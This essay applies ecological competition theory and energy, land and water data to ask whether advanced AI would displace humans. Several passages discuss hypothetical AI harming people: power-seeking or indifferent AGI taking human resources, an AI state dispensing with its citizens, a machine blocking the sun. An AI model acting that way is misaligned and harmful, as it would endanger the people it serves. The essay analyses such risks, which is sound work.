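# Niche Partitioning Between AI Systems and Humans: Would Advanced Machines Compete With People for Resources?

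## The argument from separate niches and the ecology behind it

Niche partitioning between AI systems and humans is the idea that advanced machines and people could coexist because they would use different resources, or the same resources in different places. In ecology, the term describes how similar species share a habitat such as a forest or a pond. Writers on artificial intelligence use the idea to answer a worry about extinction. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) presents that worry as an analogy: people dominate other animals, and have wiped some out, mainly because people are cleverer, so machines cleverer than people could do the same to people.

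The analogy assumes that the newcomer needs what the resident has, and perhaps it would not. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion article from 2023, contains the hopeful view in a few lines: people need oxygen and organic food, machines need neither, and perhaps people could talk the machines into mining the outer planets and leaving the Earth alone. Written out as premises, the argument goes:

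1. Machines need electricity, minerals and cooling, while people need food, water and air.
2. Populations with different needs do not compete.
3. Populations that do not compete do not drive each other out.
4. Therefore machines will not displace people.

Critics object that a successful lineage keeps diversifying until its members fill every niche they can reach, including the human one. If they are right, the needs of the first machines are a poor guide to the needs of later ones.

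*Economic topology ASI and the separation equilibrium*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a longer defence. It predicts that artificial superintelligences (ASI), systems far more capable than any person, will move to orbital platforms, the deep ocean or asteroids, and will want things that people have no use for. The post gives these things joke names such as "hyperwaffles" because, it argues, people would understand them about as well as medieval peasants would understand blockchain mining. It predicts that the separation would eventually be so complete that later generations might feel superintelligence had never happened.

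But making hyperwaffles could still take resources that people need, even if people have no use for the hyperwaffles themselves. One commenter points out that satisfying people's own higher values has required vast amounts of farming and strip-mining. Another doubts that people would survive the transition, and imagines a machine that blocks out the sun for a year, or even ten, while it learns to do without the Earth. The author concedes much of this, and says separation fails if machines run short of resources before they develop alternatives, if something irreplaceable exists only where people live, or if the machines' goals require the things that people value.

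### Niches, exclusion and radiation

Ecologists have disagreed about the word "niche" for more than a century. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, distinguishes three uses. Joseph Grinnell, who defined the term in 1917, meant the environmental constraints within which an organism occurs. Charles Elton stressed the role a species plays in its environment. G. Evelyn Hutchinson made the niche a property of the organism. He described a space with one axis for each condition or resource, and defined the niche as the region of that space in which the population can grow. The argument from separate needs uses the word in roughly Hutchinson's sense, to mean the resources and conditions (food, energy, space, temperature) under which a population can sustain itself.

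Hutchinson also distinguished the fundamental niche, where a population could live if it had no rivals, from the realised niche, where it does live when rivals are present. An observer who sees two populations living apart sees only their realised niches, and so cannot infer that either would stay where it is if the other weakened.

For people the boundary is hard to draw. Hamilton notes that the fundamental human niche could mean the way of life of African foragers 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, or everything people now do, including living in an Antarctic base and on the International Space Station. These ways of life use very different amounts of energy. A human body still burns about what one would expect of a mammal its size, but average energy use per head across countries was about 3,600 watts in 2014, ranging from 200 in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar. The first premise lists food,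 water and air, which are things a body needs. That may be the right list if "displace" means "drive extinct". But if it means "end the way most people now live", the premise is doubtful, because people also need electricity and minerals to live that way.

Two populations compete when each uses a resource and so leaves less of it for the other. The competitive exclusion principle holds that two populations cannot coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits both in the same way. They can avoid this through niche partitioning, in which they use different resources, or the same resource in different places or at different times. The critics have in mind adaptive radiation, in which one lineage diversifies into many forms that live in different ways.

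Competitive exclusion has at least apparent exceptions. Many species of plankton live together on a small number of resources, a puzzle known as the paradox of the plankton. A contributor to the forum thread *Have you read Drexler's CAIS proposal?* wonders whether people might persist among many AI systems in the same way. The analogy is only a suggestion, but the plankton are a reminder that exclusion is easier to demonstrate in the laboratory than in nature.

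### Gause's test tubes

The demonstration ecologists usually cite is by the Soviet biologist G. F. Gause, who described it in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew two single-celled animals, *Paramecium caudatum* and the smaller *Paramecium aurelia*, on the same bacteria. He put twenty of each into a tube holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution at 26°C. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid and added fresh liquid with a measured dose of bacteria, so that food arrived at a steady rate, much as sunlight does in nature. He followed these cultures for 25 days.

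Gause got his clearest numbers from a further set of experiments, in which he corrected the acidity of the water and cut the food. Growing alone, *P. caudatum* levelled off at 64 units of volume and *P. aurelia* at 105. He compared volumes because the species differ so much in size. Ecologists call this limit the carrying capacity, *K*, meaning the population that an environment can sustain when no competitor is present.

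When grown together, the two species went through two phases. In the first, which lasted about five days, both grew because there was still unused food. By the end of it, the tube held about 25 units of *P. caudatum* and 65 of *P. aurelia*. Each unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so the mixture was eating as much as 25 × 1.64 + 65 = 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, which is almost exactly what the tube could support. Gause used 1.64 as his first approximation to the competition coefficient, now usually written α. This coefficient measures how much one unit of a rival population reduces a species' growth, compared with one more unit of that species itself.

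From that point, one species could increase only if the other declined. Gause removed a tenth of the culture each day to count it, and both species multiplied to replace what he had taken. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so each day it replaced its own losses and a little of *P. caudatum*'s, until *P. caudatum* was gone.

Neither species attacked the other at any stage. In the first days *P. caudatum* grew somewhat better alongside the other species than alone, apparently because the extra feeding brought the density of bacteria closer to what suited it. An observer who stopped the experiment early would have reported a beneficial relationship. This is a reason for caution in assuming that present good relations between people and machines will last, although an experiment on *Paramecium* can't show that the same sequence would follow.

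Gause's later work with two colleagues showed that *P. caudatum* multiplies faster when the water is free of waste from one particular bacterium, while *P. aurelia* tolerates waste better. Which species wins therefore depends on which factor is scarce or harmful. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi applies the result directly to machines and people, and expects a contest over land that ends when the machines move most of their activity into space.

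Gause's later review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, credits the finding of coexistence to experiments he published in 1935; it is not in his 1934 book. He paired *P. aurelia* with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, and offered a mixed diet. *P. aurelia* fed more on the bacteria suspended in the upper layer of the liquid, and *P. bursaria* fed more on the yeast that settled at the bottom. Both survived, and within limits the mixture returned to the same proportions after a disturbance. Textbooks often show a different pair. In Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* coexists with *P. bursaria*.

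This second result supports a weaker claim than the premise that populations with different needs do not compete. It shows that populations whose needs partly differ can coexist from some starting points, but they still compete. Either species could live anywhere in the tube, and Gause described the balance as one in which the two expel one another into the zones where each is most effective. Competition kept them apart, and each lost space it could otherwise have used. From some starting mixtures, where one species suffered from waste products in the water, the usual balance never came back.

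### MacArthur's warblers

A glass tube offers few niches. The standard example from the wild is Robert MacArthur's study of five warbler species in the spruce woods of Maine and Vermont, which he carried out as a graduate student in 1956 and 1957. The birds are all small, closely related and insect-eating, and they nest in the same forests, so competitive exclusion should have left only one species. In his 1958 paper, *Population Ecology of Some Warblers of Northeastern Coniferous Forests*, MacArthur sought to find what was "preventing all but one from being exterminated by competition" (quoted in Ecological Society of America, 2016).

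His answer was that the birds feed differently. The Cape May warbler keeps mostly to the top of the tree and the yellow-rumped warbler to the bottom, with the Blackburnian, black-throated green and bay-breasted warblers largely in between. They also search differently. The bay-breasted warbler, for instance, is slow and deliberate, and probably finds more of the well-hidden caterpillars. MacArthur concluded that species can coexist only if each limits its own numbers more than it limits those of its rivals, a condition that has an exact form in the equations of competition.

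Most textbooks reproduce the picture of a tree divided into feeding zones. Sherry and Kent (2022) argue in *Extensions and limitations of MacArthur (1958)* that this picture is misleading. MacArthur claimed that the birds' habits exposed them to different prey, with some foods in common, and that this weakened competition without ending it. He never claimed that they had divided up the space in the tree. Sherry and Kent go further and doubt that the birds divide the food very much. In their view, each species specialises in where it looks, but many species together deplete a largely shared stock of insects. They cite experiments in Louisiana that kept migrating birds away from some of the vegetation. The birds collectively reduced the supply of insects, and most of the species studied put on weight faster when fewer migrants were around. More than sixty years after MacArthur's paper, how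 warblers coexist remains unsettled.

This revision poses a problem for the argument about machines. Two populations can live in separate places and still depend on the same supply of resources, and an observer who maps only their locations will miss that shared dependence.

The warblers are also one of the most dramatic adaptive radiations among North American birds, with 116 recognised species in the family. Someone who expects coexistence can cite the five species that share a tree, while someone who expects machines to diversify can cite the single lineage that has spread into a great many ways of catching insects. The Scientific American article supports coexistence by noting that new niches need not eliminate old ones. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and some of them moved into the animals' guts.

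### What it would mean for machines to compete

Unlike a *Paramecium*, which feeds itself, a data centre for now relies on a company to buy its electricity, land, water and chips. In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that AI "is not competing for resources with human beings", because people supply everything it runs on. They think mutualism, in which each population benefits from the other, is far more likely than competition.

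That is a fair description of who acquires the resources. But a firm that buys power to run its machines leaves less for other buyers, whether or not the machines want anything. In this first sense, competition between machines and people is competition among people, some of whom are spending money on machines.

The second sense requires autonomous systems that acquire resources for themselves. According to Richards and colleagues, mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, cable-laying and the logistics that connect them would first have to run without people. The competitor would then be an AI lineage, a family of systems descended from one another by copying, retraining or redesign. People would be the incumbents, the population already established when the newcomer arrives. People could also be harmed when AI systems compete with each other rather than with people.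 The Scientific American article describes two hypothetical states run by AI, one devoted to the comfort of its citizens and the other to acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second grows stronger, may absorb the first, and may eventually dispense with its own citizens to save the expense of supporting them. Researchers have begun to model such questions formally, for example in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).

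In both senses, the third premise has another problem, because competition is only one of the ways in which one species can destroy another. Richards and colleagues also list hunting and changing the environment. As an example of environmental change, they cite the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and altered the atmosphere, which researchers believe helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. Few of those species can have been competing with plants. The premise therefore needs the further condition that machines leave people their food and keep the air, water and climate fit for them to live in.

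*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals differ from its makers', offers some comfort by arguing that species mostly cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other, and that people might be to AGI what plankton are to people. The post also concedes that human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, which seems to merit more weight than it gets there. Most of the indifferent pairs it counts, such as people and deep-sea animals, already live far apart, so the count can't show what an indifferent AI, one whose goals neither favor nor oppose human survival, would do to a population living on land the AI could use.

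For the conclusion to hold, then, most of the following would have to be true, though a strong enough case on one point could make up for weakness on another:

- Populations that share some resources can still coexist, under conditions that machines and people would meet.
- The needs of machines and people remain largely separate when one traces electricity and food back to land, energy, water and minerals.
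- Machines would settle mainly where people do not live, in deserts or in space.
- AI lineages would not diversify into the human niche.
- Incumbents can survive the arrival of a more capable species.
- Rising prices would not deprive people of necessities, or trade would protect them.
- Machines with no particular concern for people would still leave them the small share they need.
- Failing that, machines would go on depending on people and so have a reason to keep them alive.

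## When two populations that share resources can coexist

Machines and people would almost certainly share something, if only land and energy, so a good deal depends on how much two populations can share before one of them disappears. Ecologists usually start from a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published in the 1920s. For a human population H and a machine population M, they are:

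dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + αM) / K_H)

dM/dt = r_M M (1 − (M + βH) / K_M)

dH/dt is the rate at which the human population grows or shrinks. r_H is the growth rate per person when resources are plentiful, and K_H is the human carrying capacity without machines. The competition coefficient α converts units of machines into the equivalent units of people. If α is 0.1, ten units of machines use as much of the human carrying capacity as one unit of people. H + αM is the total crowding that people experience, and the large bracket is the fraction of the carrying capacity still unused. Growth stops when the crowding reaches K_H, and beyond that the population shrinks. In the machine equation, r_M and K_M have the same meanings, and β converts units of people into the equivalent units of machines.

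Applying these equations to machines has some precedent. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021), a mathematics thesis, notes that modellers already use them for new technologies replacing old ones and for rival businesses. It makes little difference whether a unit of machines is a robot or a megawatt of computing. Doubling the size of the unit doubles α and halves K_M, so αK_M, the quantity that matters, stays the same.

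To see why, suppose that the machines have filled their capacity, so that M = K_M, and that people have dwindled to almost nothing. With H close to zero, the growth rate per person is r_H (1 − αK_M/K_H). This is positive only if αK_M is smaller than K_H. In other words, people can recover only if the full machine population, converted into people, would not fill all the room there is for people. By the same reasoning, a few machines can multiply in a world full of people only if βK_H is smaller than K_M. Together the two conditions give four outcomes:

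| | Machines can grow when rare | Machines cannot grow when rare |
|---|---|---|
| **People can grow when rare** | Both persist | Only people persist |
| **People cannot grow when rare** | Only machines persist | Whichever has a big enough head start persists |

*The interplay of selection and dormancy in a Moran model* (2026) uses the term "founder control" for the case in the bottom right-hand corner, the only one of the four in which arriving first affects which population survives.

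The conditions for coexistence don't depend on either population's growth rate. Machines that could copy themselves in a minute would reach their capacity sooner, but that alone would not make them win. Growth rates do matter if something keeps removing members of both populations, as Gause did with his daily samples. A steady loss at rate m lowers a population's effective capacity from K to K(1 − m/r), a larger reduction when the growth rate r is low. War or disease could therefore make the human growth rate matter.

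### A small overlap and a large population

Suppose K_H is 10, counted in billions of people, and K_M is 10,000 units of machines. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured α for people and machines. Let α be 0.0005, so that a unit of machines uses one two-thousandth as much of the human carrying capacity as a unit of people does. At capacity, the machines take up 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 units of it, which leaves a human population of about 10 − 5 = 5. Even this small overlap halves the human population. If α is 0.001, the machines take up all 10 units and the human population at equilibrium is zero.

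This arithmetic ignores the effect of people on machines. The exact human equilibrium is (K_H − αK_M) / (1 − αβ). With α = 0.0005 and β = 1, including that effect raises the equilibrium only from 5 to about 5.0025. Even if each unit of people limited the machines' growth as much as 500 units of machines (β = 500), people would level off at about 6.7. The threshold stays at α = 0.001 because β does not affect whether people can grow when rare.

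So a small overlap does not protect people if machines are abundant enough, because the coefficient describes the effect of one unit of machines, and people would face the combined effect of all of them. Unless the overlap is zero, we have to know how many machines there will be before we can assume that populations with different needs do not compete.

However, only machines that draw on resources people use count towards M. If 9,000 of the 10,000 units run on asteroids and take nothing from the Earth, the M in the human equation is 1,000. An α of 0.001 then reduces the human population by one unit instead of all ten. This is a good reply to the example, and the best one available to someone who expects separation.

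Coexistence based on living in different places depends on the machines staying in theirs. Chesson explains in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* that giving a species more of a habitat that only it uses can harm a rival that never goes there. The species becomes more numerous in that habitat, some of its members disperse, and it competes more strongly with the rival in the habitats they share. Machines that built up resources on asteroids could likewise compete more strongly with people if they sent equipment back to Earth. However, the model behind this argument assumes that each consumer takes every resource at a fixed rate. If machines instead gave up farmland once they had something better, people would face less competition than the model predicts.

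The example also treats machines as a single population. With several AI lineages, people can grow when rare only if the sum α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … stays below K_H, so many lineages with small effects could together prevent this even if none could alone. The figure of 0.0005 is also optimistic. According to the thesis on evolution equations, when one population can use everything another lives on and also has further resources of its own, the coefficient against the other population is at least 1. If machines could use whatever people use, and a unit of each consumed about the same amount, the coefficient against people would be far above the level at which they are excluded.

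### Who can live on less

The competition equations include only the effect of one population on another, not the food, land or electricity they compete for, so an α estimated in one situation is hard to apply to another. Zhang and Becks (2025), in *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, cite work showing that such estimates shift with water and nutrient levels. An α estimated from today's data centres would probably be a poor guide to how machines that mined their own metals would compete with people.

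The ecologist David Tilman's approach starts from the resource. As a population grows it uses up what it lives on, until births only just replace deaths. The resource level at which this happens is called R* ("R-star"), and when several species depend on a single limiting resource, the one with the lowest R* excludes the rest. For a simple case, *Competition*, a course text from Utrecht University, derives the formula:

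R* = h / (R₀ − 1)

Here h is the resource level at which births run at half their maximum rate, and R₀ is the number of offspring an individual would leave in its lifetime if the resource were unlimited. Suppose population A has h = 10 and R₀ = 6, and population B has h = 4 and R₀ = 2. A can survive on a resource level of 2, while B needs 4. A therefore consumes the resource until it falls to 2, and B starves even though the two populations never come into direct contact.

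The rule has done well in tests. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about three-quarters of tests supported Tilman's theory. *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition* describes an 11-year experiment with six prairie plants. In six of the eight pairings, one species could live on both less nitrate and less light than its partner, and it always displaced that partner. In the other two, one species needed less nitrate and its partner needed less light. Both survived, though this difference may not be why. Most of the evidence comes from grassland and algae, so it may not apply to competition for electricity. Still, the rule suggests that machines could gain an advantage over people, because a human body needs about as much food now as it did a thousand years ago, while engineers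 can keep lowering what a machine needs to do a given job.

*The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* lists three conditions under which two populations that share two resources can coexist stably. A different resource must limit each population, each must consume relatively more of the resource that limits it, and the environment must supply the two resources in suitable proportions. Given a suitable supply of both, people and machines could coexist if farmland limited people, electricity limited machines, and each consumed relatively more of its own limiting resource. However, farmland and electricity may not be separate resources, since solar farms can use farmland to generate electricity.

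Fairly few pairs of algae seem to meet the requirements for coexistence. Zhang and Becks grew 12 species separately, measured what each needed and consumed, and used the results to predict the make-up of 960 mixed communities. Their predictions were 83% accurate, compared with 54% for random shuffling. They then checked all 66 possible pairs of species against the requirements on limitation and consumption. Only 8 pairs met both when the resources were nitrate and phosphorus, which an alga needs together, compared with 15 when they were nitrate and ammonium, either of which can supply nitrogen. This is because an alga tends to consume less of whichever essential nutrient limits its growth, which is the opposite of what coexistence requires. People need food and water together, so their situation is like the nitrate and phosphorus case, where fewer pairs qualified. Machines can run on electricity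 from many sources, and could in principle switch away from a source that people also needed.

### Niche differences and fitness differences

Chesson's own theory, the most influential modern account of coexistence, reduces all this to two quantities. Niche overlap, written ρ, runs from 0 for populations that share nothing to 1 for populations that use resources in identical proportions. Average fitness, written κ, is roughly what a species can harvest when resources are at their fullest, minus what it needs to maintain itself, divided by how sensitive its growth is to scarcity. Two species coexist if:

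ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

For two species to coexist, the difference between their niches must outweigh the difference in their fitness. If ρ is 2/3, one species can be up to 1.5 times as fit as the other without excluding it. If ρ is 0.01, one species can be up to 100 times as fit.

In the notation used here, the overlap ρ is √(αβ), and the fitness ratio κ_M/κ_H is (K_M/K_H) × √(α/β). In the worked example, with β = 1 and α = 0.0005, overlap is about 0.022, so people could survive alongside machines up to 45 times as fit. The machines are about 22 times as fit, so people persist. With α = 0.001, overlap is about 0.032, which lowers the limit to about 32. The machines' advantage rises to exactly that limit, so an overlap of about 3% is enough to exclude people.

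People who argue that machines and humans would have separate needs are claiming that ρ is small, and they may well be right. Their opponents tend to stress how capable the machines would be, but capability is not quite the same as κ, which measures fitness in the sense of the ability to turn resources into more of oneself. A stupid machine that built copies of itself out of topsoil might have a very high κ, and a brilliant one would have a low κ if it had no tendency to multiply.

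Chesson's measure of overlap also gives more weight to resources that renew slowly. Sharing an aquifer that takes centuries to refill would count for more than sharing a river, even if both parties drew the same amount from each.

Ecologists have applied this theory too broadly. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, complain that people wrongly cite the theory as proof that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably. They add that it works best with a single limiting factor and is usually inadequate for large communities. It would be hard to apply to a world with many AI lineages and many shared inputs.

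### Ways round exclusion

For a large class of models, the number of species that coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of factors limiting them. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a limiting factor can be a predator or a pattern in space or time as well as a food. More species can therefore coexist than there are foods. The limit also applies only at equilibrium, which some communities may never reach.

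The best-known example is the paradox of the plankton. Many species of drifting algae share well-stirred water, where nutrients run very short in summer. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked why one species had not displaced the rest, and suggested that their competition never finishes. Bacteria in steady conditions breed so fast that one strain can win before anything changes. Birds and mammals live for years, so each species must already be able to cope with every season, and competition among them also runs its course. Algae, with generations of days or weeks, fall in between. By the time one species is close to winning, the season has changed and no longer favors it. More recent work, summarized in *Ecological modelling of hycean worlds* (2026), a paper on possible life on ocean planets, adds another cause. Competition among the species can itself produce chaotic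 swings in their numbers, even in steady conditions.

The comment likening people among AI systems to plankton replied to a forum post, *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?* The post argues that superintelligence may take the form of many specialised agents, partly because signals take so long to cross the solar system. But plankton coexist because conditions keep swinging back in favour of whichever species is losing, not because there are many competitors, and on Hutchinson's scale people belong with the birds and mammals. Technology changes fast enough to upset a contest that lasts for decades. Unfortunately for people, it mostly changes in one direction, and Chesson's theory of fluctuations assumes that they are small and have no long-run trend.

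Even regular fluctuations may do little to help competitors coexist. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two kinds of forager that lived on the same resource and differed only in how readily they bred. In a constant environment, ten fast breeders introduced among a hundred slow ones eliminated them every time, after about 650 generations on average. When summers and winters alternated, the two sometimes coexisted, but only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates. The slow breeders carried stores into winter, while the fast ones recovered quickly from very low numbers. The closest parallel for machines is probably electricity, since a data centre could run when power is plentiful and idle when people need it. That would ease one shortage, but only while someone had a reason to let the machines idle.

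Differences between places can also allow coexistence, and are perhaps the most promising route for people. In *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026), species live on many patches where conditions vary at random. A species that does worse than its rivals on average can still establish itself, because its population builds up wherever conditions suit it at the time. People might likewise persist in regions where machines did badly. In Chesson's account, however, separate habitats work like separate resources only if populations consume and replenish their resources locally. Grain, fuel and metals are shipped around the world, so machines elsewhere could still cause shortages in a region that has none.

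Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012), in *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, find that two species can coexist even on one resource in a perfectly uniform space. In their simulation, offspring occupy at most a third of the sites around the parent, and the weaker species spreads through the gaps. The result is fragile, since it depends on where the first individuals start and fails if the grid has an odd number of sites along each side. It also requires the stronger species to reproduce moderately, and people worried about machines doubt that machines would.

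Two populations can also coexist by using the same resource at different ages. Girel and Richard (2026), in *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, model two populations that exploit a resource which arrives at a constant rate and then ages, as when one predator hunts young prey and another hunts adults. They prove that both populations can persist stably if they exploit different ages, among other conditions. In earlier models, the competitors had ages but the resource did not, and competitive exclusion remained the rule. It is hard to think of a resource people live on that machines would want only when it was new or only when it was old. Second-hand computer hardware fits the pattern, but people don't need it to survive. The arrangement also favours the population that takes the resource young, because it leaves less to grow old for the other.

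### Agents that plan, trade or fight

All these models assume that competitors consume resources in fixed ways, but people and machines could change their habits. They could also change the carrying capacities. Machines that improved farming would raise K_H, perhaps by more than their own use of land lowered the human population. People who saw αK_M approaching K_H could try to limit the number of machines. However, the test of growing when rare overstates people's prospects, because it assumes that a tiny population grows as readily per head as a large one. Some species need a minimum number to grow at all, which ecologists call an Allee effect. A society that depends on hospitals and fertiliser plants may have a similar threshold, and could collapse well before its population reaches zero in the equations.

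Trade has at least a rough parallel among microbes. *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle* (2026) describes how species that live on one another's waste products create new niches, so that many can coexist on very few supplied resources. Hutchinson noted a case closer to what people hope for with machines. An alga that is more efficient overall may need a vitamin that only a less efficient species makes, and the two can then coexist stably because the stronger species depends on the weaker one. In the competition equations, this amounts to making α or β negative. The equations keep that sign constant, but a machine lineage might learn to make for itself what it had needed from people.

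Modeling conflict requires different equations. *Serious Games* (2025) proposes research using the war of attrition, a game in which two rivals lose more the longer they stay in a contest, and the one that holds out longer takes the prize. It suggests that repeated contests between people and AI might settle into conventions for sharing or into lopsided equilibria, but it has no result yet about who would yield. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) adds war deaths and the births lost because of war to the standard equations. The model was built for civil wars and assumes that everyone on both sides consumes the same amount, so it would need rebuilding before it could describe people and machines. Even so, it allows for one population to destroy another that it could have lived beside indefinitely, which the standard equations do not.

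## What machines and people both need

According to the first premise, machines need electricity, minerals and cooling, while people need food, water and air. These needs overlap a good deal once we include the resources used to supply them. Farmers need land, fresh water, fertiliser and fuel to grow food, and power companies need land, fuel, metals and often fresh water to generate electricity. The extent of competition then depends on how much of the shared resources each side uses and how easily it could use something else.

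### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, the power that 550 million human bodies use at roughly 100 watts each. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. These totals include ordinary computing such as streaming, but electricity use is growing faster in AI-focused data centres, where it rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole.

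The share is higher in the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centers used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and expect 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. They multiply the number of chips that firms have bought or plan to buy by the power each chip draws, and they assume no technical breakthroughs or shortages of grid power. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that works for the power industry, gives a similar range of 9% to 17%.

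Even Smith and colleagues attribute only a third of the growth they forecast in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centres. Worldwide, buildings accounted for nearly 45% of the growth in 2025, followed by industry, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the IEA forecasts 3.6% growth in 2026, driven partly by air conditioning, electric vehicles and data centres. So far, people compete for electricity mostly with other people, who use it for heating, cooling and industry.

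Machines need electricity, though it can come from any source. Roughly 700 million people still live without it, but cities need it to pump water, refrigerate food and run hospitals, so a city that lost its supply for long would lose much of its population too. Machines and people also both depend on natural gas to some extent. Most nitrogen fertiliser is made from gas, and roughly half the world's people eat food grown with that fertiliser. Data centre developers who can't get a grid connection quickly have begun to burn gas on site, and the IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may be powering data centres by 2030.

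### What data centres do to household bills

The clearest evidence that data centres cost other people money comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price by auction, normally three years ahead. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 and $269.92 for 2025/26. In the three auctions since then it has been between $325 and $333, and a temporary cap has kept it from going higher. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator. They also report that average electricity bills in New Jersey rose 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of the auctions, and call data centres the main cause of the risk of a shortage.

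Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that Joseph Bowring, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four. Divided among the 66 million people PJM serves, $6.3 billion is about $95 each for one year, although businesses pay some of that directly.

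Capacity payments, however, made up only about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, Utility Dive reports. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and that data-centre load made up 9% of them. If that 9% captures the whole effect of data centres, they account for at most about $5 billion of the $18 billion rise.

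Some analysts blame PJM itself. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how many power plants to pay for, and they estimate that its errors will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about the computing industry, which is a reason for some caution. But their complaint is compatible with Bowring's, because a badly designed auction can turn a moderate increase in demand into a very large increase in price.

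The effect is hard to find outside PJM. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in retail rates in some American counties after the first data centre arrived. The E3 report also points to places where rates rose most while demand fell. According to the IEA, results differ because some places have more spare capacity than others. Where supply is tight, new demand forces companies to build, which may raise prices. Where plants stand idle, a steady new customer spreads their fixed costs more widely, and prices can fall.

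The buyers of power in PJM are companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, not the machines themselves, and they sell services to people, including some of the households whose bills have gone up. In March 2026 these firms pledged at the White House to protect consumers from the cost, which Bowring says is impossible under PJM's current rules. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. Several states are considering taxes or moratoriums, and developers have cancelled some major projects amid local opposition. These restraints work on firms that need permits, customers and a reputation, and would work on autonomous machines only if the machines needed something similar.

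### Land, water and metals

Farming takes up about 48 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's land. Data-centre buildings take up very little, so most of the land that machines use is for generating their power. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and including the gaps between panels. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Generating that much from solar farms would take about 11,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the area of Jamaica and about 0.02% of the area used for farming. Machines would have to use more than 4,000 times as much electricity as the 2030 forecast, or about twelve doublings, to need as much land as farming does.

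Machines can also do without farmland far more easily than people can. They can run on gas or nuclear power, which take much less land than solar, or put solar panels in deserts. People could grow food indoors under lamps, but crops turn only about 1% of the electricity into food energy. Feeding one person, whose body runs on 100 watts, would therefore take about 10 kilowatts. The world now uses about 2.4 kilowatts of energy per person for all purposes. This difference helps people as long as machines have some reason to choose the less convenient site. If they have none, it makes things worse, because people would lose land they can't do without.

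Data centres use little water in total but can use a lot locally. Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, reports that individual data centres withdraw between 270 gallons and 3.9 million gallons a day. At a typical site, 74% of that evaporates or otherwise becomes unavailable to other users in the same basin. In a University of California article, Danelski reports that daily use can rise to between six and ten times the average in hot weather, and that some facilities under construction have allocations of up to 8 million gallons a day, enough for several small towns. A town has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for the peak, even if it needs that capacity for only a few days a year.

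Most of the water goes to generating the electricity, and estimates of that amount differ widely. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited in Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, American data centres used 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and twelve times as much indirectly, for a total of about 220 billion gallons. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici studied 472 large American data centres and estimated water use at about 300 billion litres (80 billion gallons) a year, according to Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). They attribute roughly three-quarters of it to electricity.

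Part of the disagreement is about whether to count hydropower. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the Berkeley figure includes it. Hydropower consumes far more water than other sources do, but much of that water evaporates from reservoirs, many of which would exist without data centres. Leaving hydropower out, ITIF uses an average of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour for plants that make electricity from heat. At that rate, a data centre that drew a steady gigawatt from such plants would account for about 4 billion gallons a year.

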